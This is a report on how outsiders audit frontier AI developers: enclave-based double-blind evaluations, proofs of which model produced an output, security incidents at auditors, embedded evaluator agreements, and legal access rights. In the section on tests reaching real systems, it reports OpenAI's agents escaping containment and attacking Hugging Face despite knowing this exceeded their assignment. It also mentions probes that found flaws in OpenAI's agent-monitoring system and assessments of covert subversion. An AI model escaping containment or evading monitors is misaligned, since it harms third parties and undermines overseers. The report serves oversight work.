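Confidential computing can hide the model's weights from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, and outsiders can check this signature before they send any data. The signing key is derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip.

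Enclaves normally protect a customer from the cloud company that owns the computer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how one enclave can also protect two users from each other:

1. The developer and the evaluator each check the signed hash to confirm which software the enclave is running.
2. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the test questions and the code for the test.
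3. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two have agreed on.

Each side may black out secret parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can therefore approve code that it cannot fully read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*) also built a prototype that runs audits in enclaves when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other.

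### The AVERI and Google DeepMind pilot

In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit headed by Miles Brundage, used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

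An earlier trial by Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024 used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both efforts. The table shows who could see what in AVERI's test.

| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | yes | no |
| Code that runs the model | yes | in part |
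| Test prompts | no | yes |
| Model's answers | no | yes |
| Findings | a confidential report from AVERI | yes |

MINT reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and that AVERI took no payment for the work. Nobody published a safety score for the model, so the public can learn about the method from the pilot but nothing about Gemini.

The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. An enclave's guarantee holds as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude, and in this case Google was both the cloud company and the party that was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild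 the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code.

The pilot made it much harder for Google to look at the prompts, and none of this suggests that Google did. But Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than the pilot can support. Running the enclave in another company's cloud, with independent attestation, would make the claim more convincing.

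Enclaves also have limits that better software would not remove. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that enclaves typically give little protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are not yet practical for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, but a model with two trillion one-byte weights would need at least 25 such GPUs, joined by encrypted connections.

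The extra computing time is a smaller obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5 per cent, although that figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, not from the pilot. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

### Checking that the weights are the same

An enclave does not by itself show that the developer loaded the same model it offers to the public. A commitment, which is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it, can help. A hash of the model's weights is a simple example.

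Suppose a developer hashes its file of weights on 1 March and publishes the resulting 64-character string. On 10 March, an auditor tests the model in an enclave that hashes the weights as it loads them, and the two strings match. In September, a regulator suspects that the developer has replaced the model, so an inspector uses an enclave to hash the weights running on one of the public service's computers. If the string is the same, that computer has the audited weights, because changing even one weight would produce a completely different string.

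A match between weight hashes does not verify the system prompt, filters or tools, which would need their own hashes. A mismatch shows that the weights changed, but not whether the change matters, since a small correction and the removal of all safety training both produce a new hash. The inspector has also checked only one computer on one day, so the developer could be running other weights elsewhere.

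A proof attached to each reply would close that last gap. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if the reply did not come from that model. This is called a zero-knowledge proof because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

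These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers, known as matrices. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. A checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether:

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

If each matrix is 8,000 by 8,000, computing *C* the usual way takes 512 billion multiplications, but the check takes only 192 million. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near two billion, a wrong *C* has at most about a one-in-two-billion chance of passing. Actual proof systems use more complex checks that cover every step of the model and require only the fingerprint of the weights.

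### What proofs cost

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs of FlashProve, which Anthropic tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports the costs of a rival system tested on Qwen2.5-32B.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active per token | 32 billion |
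| Length of text in the test | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second | about 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check it on one processor thread or core | about 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The two systems' overhead ratios are not directly comparable because the researchers measured them against different software. Both systems are much faster than earlier ones. Infobae, citing Anthropic, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model.

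At these prices, few developers would prove every reply, but an audit needs far fewer proofs than a public service. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Proving 1,000 test answers of that length would cost about $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* proposes combining such proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal the weights, so a developer who wants to keep them secret would need a system like FlashProve.

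The main limitation is that both systems prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the calculations, so both systems use a version that works in whole numbers. Sable's version picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. The developer would therefore have to offer the whole-number version to the public, and the auditor would have to test that version.

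FlashProve does not cover the random sampling that chatbots normally use, and its main test checked only one generated token per request. Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. The company has not announced any use of the system in its commercial services.

Proofs about training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needed roughly half an hour to commit to a model's 13 billion weights, then about two minutes to prove the model's calculations on 512 tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

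Checking a random sample of replies takes less computation. The developer first commits to records of all its replies, and the auditor then chooses which to check, so the developer cannot prepare those in advance. If 300 randomly chosen replies all pass, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent came from a different model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends checking such samples on computers with no outside connection, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature enough to be the better choice.

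Another way to save work is to check only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares such a method with zkLLM, an older proof system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights. The new method committed to all of the model's intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then revealed some of them for checking. Its guarantee is weaker because the unchecked parts could be wrong.

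### Auditors as targets

An auditor who holds developers' secrets, or logins to their unreleased models, is an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year and believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either.

In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server when a flaw in an app written largely by AI silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, stole a key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often involve heavy use and strange errors. The account also had no spending limit, since the developer had provided the credits for free.

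Because METR separates its teams, the researcher had no access to confidential models, which limited the damage. If the attacker had obtained a key to a model without safeguards, they could have used it for three weeks to help with serious cyberattacks. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping company keys on personal machines, started reviewing the security of apps that researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it can.

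In May, METR learned that hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were targeting it. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website exposed some unpublished data. The database was supposed to contain only material from public models, but someone had accidentally included sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher reported the bug. The hackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

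Keeping secrets in separate compartments protected them in March but not in May, when someone put data in the wrong compartment. METR now runs its public applications separately from its internal systems, issues keys that expire sooner, and has hired a head of security. It says its outside security consultant confirmed its findings on the March theft. Developers considering an auditor could reasonably ask for this kind of disclosure, since an auditor that reports no incidents may not have noticed any.

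### When a test reaches real systems

Auditors can also cause harm by accident. Tests of hacking ability often give a model tools and a target with its safeguards switched off, and only the test environment keeps it away from real computers. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the model may attack a real company's servers as part of the exercise.

OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which showed how serious a containment failure can be. Some of the agents took part even though they knew the attack was outside their assignment, so instructions were not an adequate backup when containment failed.

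By the end of August, METR had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. Developers and auditors therefore should not rely on monitoring alone to catch an escape.

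Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help by shutting down if a model altered its own weights or test environment. Detecting such changes would require repeated checks during the test, since the attestation they describe measures software as it loads. An enclave also would not stop a model that changed nothing and used a connection someone had left open.

A simpler precaution is to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before loading the model. But some tests need a connection, as UK AISI's more realistic hacking tests did. For these, an auditor can allow connections only to approved addresses, keep the logs where the model cannot alter them, and have someone on duty who can stop the test.

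## How independent are evaluators who work inside AI companies?

Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs let an auditor test a model without seeing the developer's secrets. In 2026 some developers instead tried letting a few outsiders see many of those secrets and binding them by contract. These embedded evaluators work inside the company for a period with access to some of its internal systems, so they can look for evidence themselves and depend less on documents the company selects. But the company supplies their laptops and logins and may decide which staff they meet. Their findings are worth much less if the company can also influence what they conclude or publish.

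### Lessons from financial auditing

An auditor's independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who can cut material from the report, and what other business the auditor does with the company. Companies have long hired and paid their own financial auditors, and two well-known failures show the risks of this arrangement.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a serious objection to the accounts could have cost the firm $52 million a year. In 2002 Congress barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made committees of independent directors responsible for hiring auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects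 audit firms and is funded mostly by fees on listed companies.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several of those years, EY reportedly relied on documents from a trustee and did not check with the bank that was supposed to hold much of the money. Germany's audit oversight body later fined EY and temporarily barred it from some new audits.

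Andersen had a financial reason to be lenient, while EY trusted evidence it could have checked at the source. Embedded evaluators can have either problem. A non-profit that takes no money from a developer may still be unable to check what the developer's staff tell it.

### Who could edit earlier evaluations

Before embedded evaluation, developers often had final approval over what outside evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and that OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts OpenAI published treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with any work the assessor produced by using the model. If an assessor found a model dangerous and OpenAI shelved it as a result, the assessor would still need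 written permission to publish the finding.

METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Readers can learn from these disclosures that the developer had some influence, but not what it changed.

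OpenAI also tried embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

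### The September promises

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to follow, giving evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

The same month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

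Despite the promises, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

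Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This was a change from OpenAI's 2025 terms, which required its approval of the whole publication, and from the summer pilot, which did not let evaluators disclose redactions on their own.

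### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of evaluator. The table is based on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | what a narrow investigation needs | more information | close to an employee's |
| Anthropic can block publication | yes | no | no |
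| Anthropic can require redactions | yes, through its approval | yes | yes |
| Evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | not promised | yes | yes |
| Evaluator named in October | SecureBio | none | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. The tiers therefore work partly as a probation period, in which new evaluators show that they can do the work and keep secrets. That is understandable, but it means an evaluator needs approval to publish its first report from the same company that will decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

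Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged communications and model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it after internal approval when the stakes justify doing so. The METR team also works separately from its colleagues, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its material.

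Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms are a clear improvement on those for Opus 5.5 a month earlier.

The first results, METR's heavily redacted assessment of AI research at Anthropic, show that even narrow categories of redaction can cover much important evidence. Details about training and computing power are commercially valuable, but they also help show how quickly a company's models are improving. No definition of a trade secret will remove this overlap. METR has the right to discuss the redactions, so readers can at least learn how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

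### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each of which has a separate assessment task. According to ITPro, OpenAI promised "deep access" to internal models and systems, which can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. The table draws on press reports and on excerpts from the announcements quoted in the blog thezvi.

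| Assessor | Subject | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | four months, with a team of six | selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff | two reports, with redactions |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | not announced | checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | findings, with redactions |
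| Transluce | quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | selected models, the tests and results, safety case documents, approved staff | nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | models' internals during training | not announced | internal models and systems | some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

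In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed. The two had also preliminarily agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but had not settled its scope.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims:

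- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not bring subversion out
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and will list the questions it could not assess.

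Another rule covers anything Apollo learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it in what the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, because the engineer might be mistaken, and an attestation commits OpenAI to a statement that others can later check. But if the engineer is right, the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, readers will learn that Apollo could not report something, but not that the monitoring system was off.

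Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Helping a company find and fix faults during training may do a great deal for safety, but the announcement included no claim that Goodfire would publicly judge. The blog's author thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, although Goodfire may still have future dealings with OpenAI in mind.

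### Less access than an employee has

Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Access to those messages matters because staff may discuss a worry with one another long before anyone puts it in a formal document.

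Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee cannot raise a problem in confidence through Apollo. METR had proposed in October that evaluators be able to interview staff privately.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property protection. Companies need some exceptions like these, but Apollo may find it hard to check whether sharing something was really infeasible.

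OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to meet staff who are not on the approved list, and they can use a process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on external assurance, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

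That may be true of the claims in the four agreements, but the agreements still provide much less than the employee-like access Altman promised. The narrow scopes harm the assessors' independence less than the control over conversations does. A report on one training run can be reliable if it is limited to that run, but evaluators who can hear only from approved staff have no good way to find out what they are missing. The blog thezvi also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

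### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need company staff to be willing to speak to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation.

The Wall Street Journal first reported OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

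The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that the company had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he had heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, the three urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

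OpenAI said the next day that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to embedded assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say what the breach was.

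Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI may have strong evidence that it is keeping private, as employers often do, and the researchers have published only their side. Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage staff from helping evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports Balesni saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

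Clear rules about what employees can share would help both the company and its staff. Anthropic's rule for METR lets employees share everything outside a few listed categories, so they can usually tell what is safe to say. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo relies on a list of approved people, which gives everyone else a reason to stay silent.

### Money and other business

Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its first embedded evaluator, named in September, fits this requirement poorly. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business that the consulting firm Accenture bought in 2026, and is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years.

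Anthropic and Accenture also sell AI together. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty reported that Claude was too unreliable for business use, it would be criticising a product that its parent company helps to sell. This is close to Arthur Andersen's position at Enron, and the kind of tie that the evaluators wanted to rule out in their open letter. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had a similar partnership with OpenAI, so having Faculty evaluate OpenAI's models instead would not solve the problem.

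Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. In October, Faculty's access and reporting rules were still under discussion. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work. A simple fund could, for example, charge developers in proportion to their spending on computing power, while someone else chose the evaluators. The levy for America's audit oversight board works on a similar principle, although it pays for inspecting auditors and not for the audits themselves.

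OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results. Under that policy, assessors can't lose their payment over unfavorable findings, but wanting another contract could still influence them.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens. It can afford to refuse payment because other donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR. The free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than 1 per cent of that amount.

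METR therefore depends on developers much more for access than for money. It could not study unreleased models without their cooperation, and the Hugging Face report was affected by its wish not to deter other companies. METR and Redwood also changed that report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who now heads the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

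Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because they think it is too close to Anthropic. Both have links to the same AI safety movement. Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to rule out by contract than payments are. They may not always favor the developer, since people who worry about AI may be especially hard on the companies that build it. METR's published work, especially its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey on automated research, is some evidence against the charge. More evaluators with different backgrounds would make it easier to see whether one group's assumptions had shaped a result. Anthropic is talking to several, including Hugging Face, but Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry, has bought Hugging Face, and that raises the question of commercial ties again.

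### Can six people cover a company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while trying to design its own tests. Some material would go unreviewed, and readers might mistake a few checks for a full inspection. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the same announcement the best news he had seen all week, because companies rarely volunteer this much access.

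Krell is right about the whole company. Apollo's six people at OpenAI, each working 40 hours a week, would have about 4,100 hours in four months. Reading one transcript of three million tokens takes roughly 150 hours, so the entire team could read about 27 if it did nothing else. They will have to read a sample or have AI agents do much of the reading, and reading by AI agents proved unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation.

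Six people can do much better with a specific question. They can test whether a monitoring system catches sabotage by attacking it themselves. The two researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot found several vulnerabilities in three weeks. A small team can also draw records at random, which gives the company little chance to steer it towards favourable ones. But the team must draw the sample from the company's systems itself. If it has to ask for each dataset, as the Hugging Face investigators did, the company could steer even a larger team.

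Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks early, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell objects that big banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. A more important difference is that regulators appoint bank examiners and decide how many to send, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, agreed on what each would examine, and could decline to renew the arrangement after a critical report.

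## What access does the law guarantee?

A legal right of access would limit developers' control over what outsiders see, but few such rights exist at the end of 2026. The strongest belongs to a regulator in the European Union. The first American legal requirement for independent audits of frontier developers takes effect in 2028.

| Law or bill | Who examines the developer | What they may demand | From | Maximum penalty |
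|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the European Commission and experts it appoints | documents, information, and access to the model up to an employee's | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | an auditor the developer hires | materials reasonably necessary for the audit | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
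| California SB 53 | no outside auditor | nothing | in force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | no outside auditor | nothing | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | an auditor the developer hires, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | materials, records, staff and systems | a year after enactment for the audit | $1 million per violation per day for the audit duty |

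### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act already requires, and for any further information it needs to assess compliance, according to Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. This power began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

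Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access to its model, or gives a misleading answer to a request for information, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules for such models. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, or €1.2 billion.

Article 92 is vague about access, mentioning only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. This goes further than AL3, the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed,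 because AL3 does not include source code or hosting infrastructure.

The regulation also addresses some practical problems that evaluators have faced. The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for its queries, so a provider cannot grant access but impose a rate limit that makes the tests useless. It can also order the provider to stop logging the Commission's activity. This protects secret test questions without a secure enclave, although the Commission would still have to trust the provider to obey or find a way to check.

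When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. This is probably wise, because METR, Apollo Research and others have tested unreleased models largely through agreements with developers, and a strict ban would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

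In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. No private evaluator has a comparable power. To use it, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate models but does not require it to evaluate any particular model or to follow a schedule. A developer could therefore go years without an evaluation, even under the strongest access rules in any of these regimes. When the Commission does evaluate a model, the access it requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

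### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators a more regular role. Signatories can use the code to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a developer arranges independent outside evaluations of a model with systemic risk before release. The developer can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. After release, the developer gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can provide this access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware, or by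 releasing the weights.

What these provisions require depends mostly on the words "adequate" and "appropriate", and the developer is the first to interpret them. A company could offer a few evaluators one week with an API, call that adequate, and wait for the Commission to disagree. Charnock and colleagues' access levels would give these words a definite meaning, but the levels have no legal force. The exception for similar models has the same weakness, since the developer also judges whether models are similar.

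### Illinois and the other states

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. The law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and must also assess the developer's internal controls.

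The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary to complete the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. The developer pays for the audit, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the fee cannot depend on the results and that neither side may have any other financial interest in the other. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, which also lists the fines, says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

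The law does give auditors a right of access, but it is probably narrower than it first appears. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but it is less clear whether it covers interviews with staff or queries to a model that the company uses only internally. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an auditor who was refused something would have to either report its own client to the state or accept the refusal and say so in the report.

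The criterion the audit applies narrows access further. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents that developers write to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but does not say how hard the testers must try. An auditor could confirm from records that the tests took place and find the company compliant without prompting the model. Access to the model might not count as "reasonably necessary" for that audit. Facebook's auditors had much the same problem under the Digital Services Act (DSA), when they adopted the company's own definition of "frequently".

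The subject matter is also narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that discriminates across a million small decisions would not meet that definition.

California and New York do not require audits of frontier developers, as Cooley (2026) points out. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework and report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, which may be not at all. New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

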